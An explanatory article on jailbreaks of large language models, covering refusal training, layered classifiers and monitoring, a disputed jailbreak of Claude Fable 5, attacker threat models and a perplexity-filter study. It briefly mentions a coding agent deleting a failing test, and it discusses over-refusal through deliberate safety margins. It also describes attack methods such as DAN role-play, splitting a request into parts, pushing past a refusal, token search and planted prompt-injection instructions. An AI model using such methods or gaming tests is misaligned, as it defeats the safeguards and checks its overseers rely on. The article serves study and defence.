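# Jailbreak attacks on large language models: the threat model and the open problems of robust refusal

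## Refusal and the safeguards around a language model

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. The companies behind the large chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have policies against certain kinds of help, such as writing malicious software or advising on biological weapons. They train their models to decline such requests and add checks around the model for cases where the training fails. Both the training and the checks are safeguards. Users began defeating safeguards within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly by typing text into the ordinary chat box, and developers are still fixing new vulnerabilities.

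### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens: words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₙ is the product of the single steps:

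P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. The probability of a response such as "I can't help with that" depends on the prompt, and every token of the prompt can affect it. An attacker who writes the prompt therefore has some influence over that probability, though only through the wording.

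Pretraining sets most of these probabilities. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. That text includes papers on viruses and write-ups of software flaws, and a model that predicts them well has learned much of what they contain. Developers can leave some of this material out. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, trained its Hy4 model on defensive cybersecurity material and excluded data on exploiting flaws, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*. But the same facts are often useful to both attackers and defenders. An engineer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an intruder would use it, and most developers want such engineers as customers.

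A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this process, people compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher rewards. The same process teaches refusal, because declining earns a higher reward than answering when a request is prohibited and a lower one when it is harmless. The lower reward matters because a model that learns to decline too readily turns away nurses and security engineers with ordinary questions, a problem called over-refusal. Newer "reasoning" models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them to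 apply the refusal policy in that reasoning.

Refusal training and other safeguards need not remove what a model learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on September 3, 2026, gives a rough measure of how much knowledge refusals can hide. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten, hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the 80% it uses as the expert mark. The 90% is an upper bound, since some of the withheld answers may well have been wrong. A score calculated this way also rises when a model refuses more, and OpenAI attributes much of Astra's apparent improvement on some of these tests to its safety training. A set of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments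 provides clearer evidence. Astra scored 55.8% even with refusals counted as failures, while a group of 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%.

### One request through a deployed system

A user might ask a commercial assistant for a program that encrypts another company's files for ransom. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts defences by where they act on such a request: in the system prompt, on the input, in the model's training, during generation, or on the finished reply.

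The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or the business whose product runs on the model, places before the user's message. A tax-advice service might tell the model to decline anything that isn't about tax, and the model would then refuse the ransomware request because it is off topic, regardless of its dangers. But the system prompt can't block anything by itself. The model processes it as tokens, just like the user's message, and it works only to the extent that training has taught the model to give it priority.

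A safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks prohibited content, may then screen the user's message. If it flags the ransomware request, the system can return a stock notice without running the main model.

If the message gets through, the model itself can refuse, either by declining outright or by giving what OpenAI calls a safe completion, a reply that keeps to what the policy allows. Here, that might be advice on protecting files from ransomware. What the model refuses can also depend on the user. Under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice from two days before the release, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher-risk.

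Other checks run while the model is writing. Some limit which tokens the software may pick. Others examine the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind with its GPT-5.6 models to detect cyber abuse. Finally, a classifier can check the reply and withhold it, which helps when the answer reveals a prohibited purpose that was hard to see in the question.

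The survey's scheme ends with the model's reply, but developers also monitor accounts for misuse across many conversations, partly after the fact, and can ban users. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked people, including scientists, whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. OpenAI relies on this kind of obstacle to hinder misuse in biology. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one safeguard because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The company presents this as a hypothesis, and it seems to fit a novice better than an expert who is missing a single fact.

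Strictly speaking, only the model refuses; a filter blocks messages, and the company bans users. The difference matters little to the user but a lot to an attacker, because wording that gets a model to comply may not get past a classifier. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. The jailbreak tests in the Astra card use the model without the production classifiers, so an attack that succeeds there may still fail against the product.

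All these stages sometimes stop people who have done nothing wrong. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no evident connection to security.

### Where the word and the methods come from

The word "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones and games consoles. iPhone owners used it for removing Apple's limits on the device so that they could install software of their choice, and PlayStation Portable owners did much the same. The word may go back further, to tools for breaking out of a "jail", which confines a program to one part of the file system on Unix-like systems. After ChatGPT appeared, users applied the word to prompts that got the chatbot to drop its rules. Kumari, in *Explained*, gives the well-known example of DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which the business press was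 covering by February 2023. DAN relied on role-play, and Xu and colleagues recall that role-play was enough to get round the policies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, then in wide use.

Jailbreaking a phone changes the software on a device that the user owns, but jailbreaking a chatbot does not change the model, which runs on the developer's computers. The next user meets the same safeguards, though people can spread the attack by sharing its text.

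The research methods have a different ancestry. By 2004 spammers were slipping innocent words into their messages to get past machine-learning filters, and from 2014 Christian Szegedy and others showed that deep neural networks for recognising images had a related weakness. An adversarial example is an image x plus a change δ, so small that a person would hardly notice it, for which the classifier f gives a different label:

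f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ below a fixed bound ε

An attacker who can inspect the network's parameters finds δ by computing the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would push the output towards the wrong label. The attacker then adjusts each pixel slightly in that direction. The attack also works on physical objects. One group 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's image recognition classified as a rifle from any angle.

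Jailbreak research borrowed much from earlier work on attacking classifiers. Researchers now use gradient search over the tokens of a prompt, a method that Xu and colleagues place in one of the largest families of attack. They also still state a threat model, an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. And they inherited some wariness about defences. As late as 2013, many people hoped that more complex, non-linear classifiers would resist attack, until Battista Biggio and others demonstrated gradient-based attacks on them. But an image attack usually has to stay close to the original image, which limits the changes a defender must consider, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Someone also has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was any help, whereas a classifier's label is simply right or wrong.

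### Why more now rests on the safeguards

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and developers now rate that themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this threshold. It confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time it had rated a model Critical, and released Astra two days later.

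In one of the tests behind the rating, OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the staff later found that the build it attacked lacked some production protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat. OpenAI calls that rating precautionary, and further laboratory studies may change it.

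OpenAI went ahead with Astra because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Refusals, classifiers and monitoring have to prevent the general public from using them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

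Anthropic's releases follow similar reasoning. In September 2026 it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, its label for abilities related to making known types of weapons. Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained low "given our current mitigations", so that judgement depends on how well the mitigations work. Weaker models can have weaker safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on its older Opus models.

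A developer can also restrict who gets access to the model. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that it also rates Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers. A general release has no such restriction, and outsiders can check only part of the case for it. OpenAI's leadership approved Astra based on an internal safeguards report, and the company published a summary that left out details that might help attackers.

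## What counts as a jailbreak

The short definition of a jailbreak works for easy cases such as DAN but is less useful when people disagree about what a safeguard was for or how much an answer helped. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the company replied that the evidence did not show a jailbreak. Deciding who was right requires a more exact definition.

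### The parts of the definition

The definition has five parts: a system S, a policy P that marks some kinds of help as prohibited, an input x that the attacker chooses, the output y that S returns, and a judge J. Let g stand for the particular help the attacker wants, such as working ransomware. Then x is a jailbreak of S when

y = S(x) and J(y, g) = true,

provided that P prohibits g and the developer meant S to withhold it. The input can be one message or a long conversation. Since the software picks tokens partly at random, the same x can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the formula describes a single run.

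The judge compares the output with g, not with x. Xu and colleagues formalize this in the same way. They transform a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into a jailbreak prompt. The judge then sees the model's response and the original prompt, but not the transformed one, because the transformation may hide the attacker's goal. For example, if the attacker disguised a request for a weapon as a scene in a play, a judge who saw only the disguised prompt might evaluate the response as a scene and miss the harm.

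Changing S alone can turn a jailbreak into ordinary use. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A partner who asks Mythos 5 for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and gets it is using the product as designed, while a member of the public who gets the same exploit out of Fable 5 has jailbroken it.

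S can also contain more than one model. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a Fable 5 user may be reading an answer from Opus 4.8. This complicates even ordinary testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Testers could try to benchmark or jailbreak Fable 5 without its classifiers, but the article points out that the public cannot reach that version.

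What counts as a jailbreak also depends on which safeguards S includes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retrospective analysis of misuse among the model's safeguards, and the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. Such monitoring can get an attacker banned, but it can't take back an answer the attacker has already read. It therefore seems best to include in S only the checks that act before the attacker receives the output. Under this definition, monitoring limits how long a jailbreak stays useful but doesn't affect whether one occurred.

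The policy varies even more than the system does. In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories. It prohibits help that benefits attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, including exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them. The classifiers are supposed to allow benign work such as debugging.

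Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it treats finding flaws that those models can find as low-risk. Fable 5's help with a given flaw can therefore go from high-risk to low-risk once another widely available model can find that flaw, even if Anthropic's policy stays the same.

### When a system withholds more than it needs to

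The definition has separate conditions for what P prohibits and what the developer meant S to withhold, because the two often differ. A developer can forbid a kind of help in its terms of use and rely on account bans to enforce the rule. A user who gets that help from S has broken the terms but has not defeated any safeguard.

The opposite mismatch is more common with Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. At launch, the margin covered nearly all biology queries, and Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users. A student who coaxed Fable 5 itself into explaining photosynthesis then would have bypassed a safeguard without learning anything dangerous.

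Anthropic uses the term "minor jailbreak" for a bypass that reaches only into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory just beyond it. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon researchers found before Fable 5's suspension in June was of this type. Under the formula, such a bypass, like the biology student's, is a jailbreak if P is everything the developer has set the system to block, but not if P includes only the help that the developer considers harmful.

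The broader reading is easier to apply, since anyone can see whether a block held, but it makes the number of jailbreaks depend on how cautious the developer was. A company that doubled its safety margin would make many more harmless "jailbreaks" possible, even if the dangerous material had become harder to reach. The narrower reading avoids this, but an outsider who gets past a block often can't tell whether the answer counts as dangerous or falls within the safety margin, because the developer sets that boundary and may not have published it in detail.

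### How published definitions differ

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers any way of getting a model to ignore or override its safeguards "to elicit outputs the model is intended to withhold". An attacker can do this with prompts, by changing the model's weights, or by removing the safety mechanisms around it. The entry therefore covers the "uncensored" models that people fine-tune to refuse less and then share online.

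Most researchers use "jailbreak" more narrowly. Zhou, Sun and Meng's 2026 survey, *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, defines jailbreaks as techniques that manipulate prompts. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model. They also rule out prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, because they want to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour. They allow a white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights and use them to search for a better prompt.

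In the notation above, an attacker who writes a prompt looks for an x that defeats S. An attacker who edits the weights replaces S with a different system, S′, and may then need no special input. MITRE has reason to group the two, since its catalogue is for defenders and the harmful output may be the same either way. But the combined category is less helpful for judging how well a model's refusals hold up. A developer who learns of a new x can retrain the model or add a filter, but cannot do this to a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered.

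The definitions also differ on which outputs count. Zhou and colleagues refer to harmful outputs, while Xu and colleagues' formal definition refers to violations of the model's safety policies, which is closer to MITRE's wording. A definition based on harm requires somebody to decide what is harmful. A definition based on the developer's policy avoids that argument, but it lets a developer reduce its number of jailbreaks by prohibiting less. If the policy allows malware, for example, getting the model to write it isn't a jailbreak. Comparing companies therefore requires a common list of requests that all their models should refuse, whatever each company's policy allows.

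Some of the disagreement is over how complete a bypass has to be. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that companies like Anthropic count only a complete and reliable bypass of every filter, while security researchers use a much looser definition. The article gives no source for this, and Anthropic's posts contradict it. The company uses the word for minor bypasses, for narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and for universal ones that unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

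### Cases at the edge

If a system answers a plain request for something dangerous because its policy never prohibited that help, no jailbreak has occurred, and the developer needs to fix the policy. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are not designed to stop people from cheating at games or getting past captchas. A plain request that the policy does prohibit is harder to classify. If a system refuses such a request 99 times out of 100, someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the runs are independent. Under the formula, this is a jailbreak even though the attacker hasn't disguised anything. It fits Xu and colleagues' version less well, since they describe the attacker as transforming a prompt that the model would normally refuse.

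In a survey of jailbreaks of AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately measure how safely a model handles undisguised harmful requests and how well it resists people who are trying to defeat it. They found that a model can do well on the first measure and still be vulnerable on the second. That seems a good reason to report the two figures separately, whether or not undisguised requests count as jailbreaks.

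Rude or off-brand replies are easier to rule out as jailbreaks. A shop's chatbot that insults a customer or recommends a competitor embarrasses the shop, but it doesn't give anyone help that the model's developer prohibits. The same is usually true of getting a model to reveal its system prompt, though people often call this a jailbreak. Anthropic does not try to prevent it with Claude and publishes the system prompts itself. MITRE's entry includes information about the system among the things an attacker might use a jailbreak to obtain. A business that had put confidential rules in its system prompt might well object to the leak, but on the basis of its own policy.

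A model may also drop its refusal and write confident instructions that don't work. Xu and colleagues' judge returns "true" only if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt, so it should return "false" for useless instructions. But a judge without the relevant expertise may be fooled, which makes these cases hard to measure. Partly wrong answers are even harder to judge. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score to a technique that produces many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to choose among them. An expert could still use a batch of answers that would leave a novice stuck. Even a completely wrong answer is a warning to the developer, since the refusal failed and the next answer may be right.

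The same dual-use output can be legitimate for one person and not for another. A penetration tester and a criminal might ask for the same exploit, and Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation usually cannot check either. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore blocked high-risk work for everyone. This makes the policy easier to apply, but it also means that a genuine tester who gets an exploit past the classifiers has bypassed a safeguard, just as a criminal would have.

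Where to put the boundary remains an unsolved problem. Anthropic described the request behind the government's action against Fable 5 as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the view that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that removing the model's ability to respond to them would make it worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, the researchers used the model much as its developer would want defenders to use it. One could still call the result a jailbreak, but the safeguard it defeated was blocking something useful.

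Models can also behave badly when nobody is attacking them. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. This isn't a jailbreak, because no attacker chose the input to get that result. The distinction matters in practice because many safeguards against jailbreaks check the user's request for signs of misuse, and an innocent request has none.

### Instructions from a third party

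In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim. The problem is that the instruction came from the page's author, since forwarding email isn't prohibited help and the assistant would rightly do it if the user asked.

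Other people use "prompt injection" for a wider category. OWASP, a software security non-profit, treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which makes sense if the term includes any text that overrides a model's instructions, whoever wrote it. Researchers who take this view often distinguish direct injection, where the user types the text, from indirect injection, where the text comes from a document or website. Under this definition, most jailbreaks are direct injections.

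Mia and colleagues separate how the attacker's text enters the system from what the attacker wants, two questions that this usage conflates. The text might come from the user, a retrieved document, the agent's stored memory, a tool or another agent. The goal might be to bypass a safety policy, steal data or redirect the agent to a different task. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy and produces something that the policy prohibits. The email theft would therefore be a jailbreak only if the hidden text defeated a safety rule against sending private data to strangers. A web page that got the assistant to write ransomware would be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

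This distinction is sensible because the two problems call for different defences. To stop a jailbreak, a system has to recognise prohibited help even when its own user asks for it, whereas stopping the email theft requires it to work out whose instructions it is following, and those instructions may look ordinary.

Agents also make the output y harder to define. Mia and colleagues found that a defence could make an agent's final reply safe while its plan, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. A judge who read only the final reply would miss this, so for an agent, y has to include what the agent did and stored along the way.

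The definition also affects how many attacks researchers count. Zhou and colleagues, who cover only text-based attacks, collected 43 methods from 36 papers. Mia and colleagues, who include attacks on agents' tools and memory, list 116, but they also searched more recent work, so scope explains only part of the gap.

### Did Pliny break the model or the system?

Less than 48 hours after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous researcher known for jailbreaking chatbots, claimed on X to have "liberated" it, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Pliny reported combining several prompting methods and said the most effective was splitting a request into parts that looked harmless separately. The evidence consisted of screenshots and what Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt. Pliny said the replies contained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives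 and psychological manipulation.

In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Fable 5's strongest protections against the most dangerous uses are classifiers that run separately from the model, and overcoming a refusal doesn't turn them off. Anthropic also examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

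A language model and the classifiers around it form a system, which shows the user the model's reply only if the classifiers let both the request and the reply through. A model-level bypass occurs when the model produces prohibited help. A system-level bypass also requires the classifiers to let that help through.

Anthropic is right about that distinction, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If the screenshots are genuine, any reply in them that Fable 5 wrote got past the classifiers before Pliny read it. Either the classifiers missed something they should have blocked, or the reply wasn't something they were meant to block. The distinction doesn't show which, so Anthropic's case depends on its other claims, about which model wrote the replies and how much they helped.

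Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 didn't write some of the answers is plausible, since the system hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Infobae also reports that Pliny listed a modified version of Opus 4.8 among the means used. An answer from Opus 4.8 could still break Anthropic's policy, but it would be weak evidence that someone had unlocked Fable 5's additional abilities.

A model-level bypass can also be a system-level one, depending on which safeguards cover the request. Infobae describes classifiers for cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and attempts to extract the model's knowledge. Psychological manipulation is not on that list, so the model's own refusal may have been the only check on such a request. If so, and if Anthropic's policy prohibited the help Pliny received on that topic, getting past the refusal was enough to defeat the system.

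Anthropic's spokesperson added that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful assistance towards high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons, which makes severity part of the definition. On June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company divided jailbreaks into minor, narrow and universal ones and described those "reported so far" as minor, without naming Pliny. A bypass that gave no meaningful help would fail the spokesperson's test but could still be a minor jailbreak under the later scheme. The later scheme is better because it lets people agree that someone got round a safeguard before they argue about how much it mattered.

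In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Schneier (2026) took a much firmer view than Anthropic, writing that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Pliny's screenshots alone can't support so strong a claim. They can show that a reply appeared, but not which model wrote it, what the classifiers did, or whether the contents would work.

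Both sides' accounts support a model-level bypass, since Anthropic itself described the method as getting the model to continue after refusing. Establishing a system-level jailbreak would require logs showing that Fable 5 wrote a particular reply, and a specialist's judgement that the reply gave help the policy prohibits. Anthropic holds the logs and Pliny chose the examples, so neither was a neutral judge. When Daily Security Review reported on the dispute, no one had independently verified either position.

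## Who the attacker is assumed to be

A safeguard that stops a bored teenager may not stop a government laboratory, so any claim that a model's refusals are robust needs a threat model. The threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge of the defence, access to the model, budget, expertise in the subject, and the consequences they face if detected.

### The dimensions of a threat model

Some attackers' goals are much easier to satisfy than others. An attacker who wants a screenshot to post online can try many prohibited topics and needs only one to work, while an attacker who wants to make a particular poison needs a correct answer about that poison. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of research on fooling image classifiers, makes a similar distinction between attackers who need one specific error and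 attackers who are content with any error.

An attacker's knowledge and access are separate, though researchers often describe them together as "black-box" or "white-box". Someone may have read a detailed description of a classifier without being able to run it, and someone who has downloaded a model may know nothing about the filters a company puts around its own copy. Mia and colleagues mostly assume a black-box attacker, who controls the user's messages and outside content such as web pages but cannot change the system prompt, the weights or the infrastructure. Their white-box attacker can also see the model's internals or information about the defence.

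Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A person in a chat window can type messages and read replies. A programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests, so an attacker can automate thousands of attempts and usually write the system prompt too. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies training examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. An attacker can use this to try to train the refusals away. Anyone who has the model's weights can do the same without the developer seeing it.

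The attacker's budget consists of queries, money and time. An attack that works once in a thousand tries is useful to someone with a script but nearly useless to someone typing by hand. Expertise can make up for a small budget, because an expert can ask narrow questions, notice wrong answers and do the familiar steps unaided. Experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, caution that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce, because production still takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated laboratory work. Analysts cited there expect people with some relevant background to benefit more, because a chatbot can help them combine public information and check whether a plan is feasible.

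Exposure is the risk of a ban or prosecution. Failed attempts on a company's servers leave records, but a ban may do little to stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the company banned the operator of a reseller platform, who returned within days. In another case, criminals stole a customer's API key and used it under that customer's name for about three weeks.

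Prosecution is less predictable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI says it goes to the police when it finds a credible threat of imminent harm, but US law does not generally require such reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 after its misuse scans flagged her account, but did not refer her to police. Canadian police allege that she killed eight people the following February.

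### Why researchers assume the attacker knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily keep a whole system secret or replace it once the enemy learns it. Security researchers have applied the same rule ever since, so they test defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

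Gilmer and colleagues explain the rule in terms of who moves first. If attackers had to commit to a method before the defender built anything, the defender could collect examples and train a model to recognise them. With a deployed product, the order is reversed: the company releases a system and attackers then look for its weak points. Let A be the set of attacks that a threat model allows. The worst-case success rate against a system S is then

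V(A, S) = max over a in A of Pr[J(S(a), g) = true],

where g is the help the attacker wants and J is the judge, as before. The maximum is over attacks on a fixed S, so it includes attacks designed specifically for S.

Enlarging A can't lower V. If testers report that an attacker with more knowledge succeeded less often, they probably didn't search hard enough. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and found worrying examples of it in papers on image classifiers. They also count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

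The assumption that attackers know the defence is too strict when the likely attackers can't learn it or wouldn't bother. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of statistical malware detection. Companies often deploy it knowing that a motivated attacker could fool it, because many attackers reuse old malware and have little incentive to do better. Similarly, a classifier that an expert can beat may still stop most of the people who ask for something dangerous.

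A company shouldn't count on its defence staying secret. The reseller in Anthropic's report had no inside information, but its developer knew enough about which biology prompts Claude rejected to write an automated test around them.

### The attackers researchers have in mind

The curious user has a chat account, some free time and perhaps a prompt copied from a forum, such as DAN. This person mainly tests the model's own refusal training. Even an imperfect safeguard helps, because someone with little at stake may give up.

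Much of the concern about biological weapons is about unskilled attackers who seek dangerous help. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from information that would let them acquire known weapons. A novice tests whether refusals and classifiers hold throughout the series of questions a project would require, including follow-ups when something goes wrong.

Criminals come back every day and accept losing accounts as part of their work. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one who sold AI-generated ransomware despite having only basic coding skills. Others only need output that looks harmless. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. A message from a fake law firm may read like one from a real firm, so stopping this kind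 of attacker depends more on account monitoring than on refusal.

The hardest test of the classifiers is an expert team, such as a group of professional testers. The team has read the published work on the defence, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and has time to look for a universal jailbreak.

A state can use money, intermediaries and false identities to try to get past identity checks and regional restrictions, and may try to breach the developer's security to steal the model's weights. It can also hide the purpose of the work from the people doing it. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of researchers worked on biological weapons and most believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. A classifier looking for signs of bad intent would find none in questions from researchers who believed this.

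People who work for states can be clumsy. According to Hoodline (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to draft a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT declined, and OpenAI banned the account and traced other activity connected to the project.

The attacker may also be another AI system. In one method that Mia and colleagues describe, a language model repeatedly refines a jailbreak prompt. Another method builds a collection of reusable strategies. These attacks test query limits and whether a refusal survives many variations on the same request. They can be expensive, and Mia and colleagues note that they often transfer poorly to strongly aligned models.

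Technical skill is a less reliable guide than it used to be to which of these attackers a company is facing. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, meaning how well actors coordinated the AI's work, now separated high-risk from low-risk actors, and technical skill no longer did. In its September report, the company said that a way of working it first documented in a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A threat model that assumes only states can run large automated operations is therefore out of date.

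### Limiting the attacker to plausible text

Some of the most successful attacks search for tokens that make the model comply, and often produce strings that no person would write. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a threat model that excludes such strings by requiring the attacker's message to be text that could plausibly occur in ordinary writing. The attacker may read the model's weights but can send only one message, and cannot remove the system prompt or write the opening of the reply.

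To decide what is plausible, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so a bigram is the case n = 2. The estimated probability that token w₂ follows token w₁ is

P(w₂ | w₁) = C(w₁, w₂) / C(w₁),

where C is the number of times a token or pair occurs. They also add one to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

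PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7).

Perplexity is a kind of average of how surprising each token is after the one before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter slides along the message eight tokens at a time and rejects it if the perplexity reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this very lenient limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

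They then ran five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped the two strongest attacks almost completely when the attacker ignored it. But when the researchers limited the attacks to tokens that would pass the filter, the attacks regained most of their success. The strongest attack, a random search over tokens, had an average success rate of 89% without the filter and 82% when adapted to it. On Llama2-7b, an older model from Meta, the drop was larger, from 82% to 63%. An attack in which another language model writes fluent prompts averaged 13% with or without the filter. The model writing the prompts was Mixtral-8x7b, which is now old, so the 13% is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

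The limit makes attacks comparable. Without it, one researcher can report a high success rate using gibberish while another reports a lower rate using readable text, and it's hard to know which attack is better. Boreiko and colleagues also count the computation each attack uses. Because the filter only looks up word-pair counts, researchers can see which rare pairs an attack depends on, and testing an adaptive attack takes fairly little computation.

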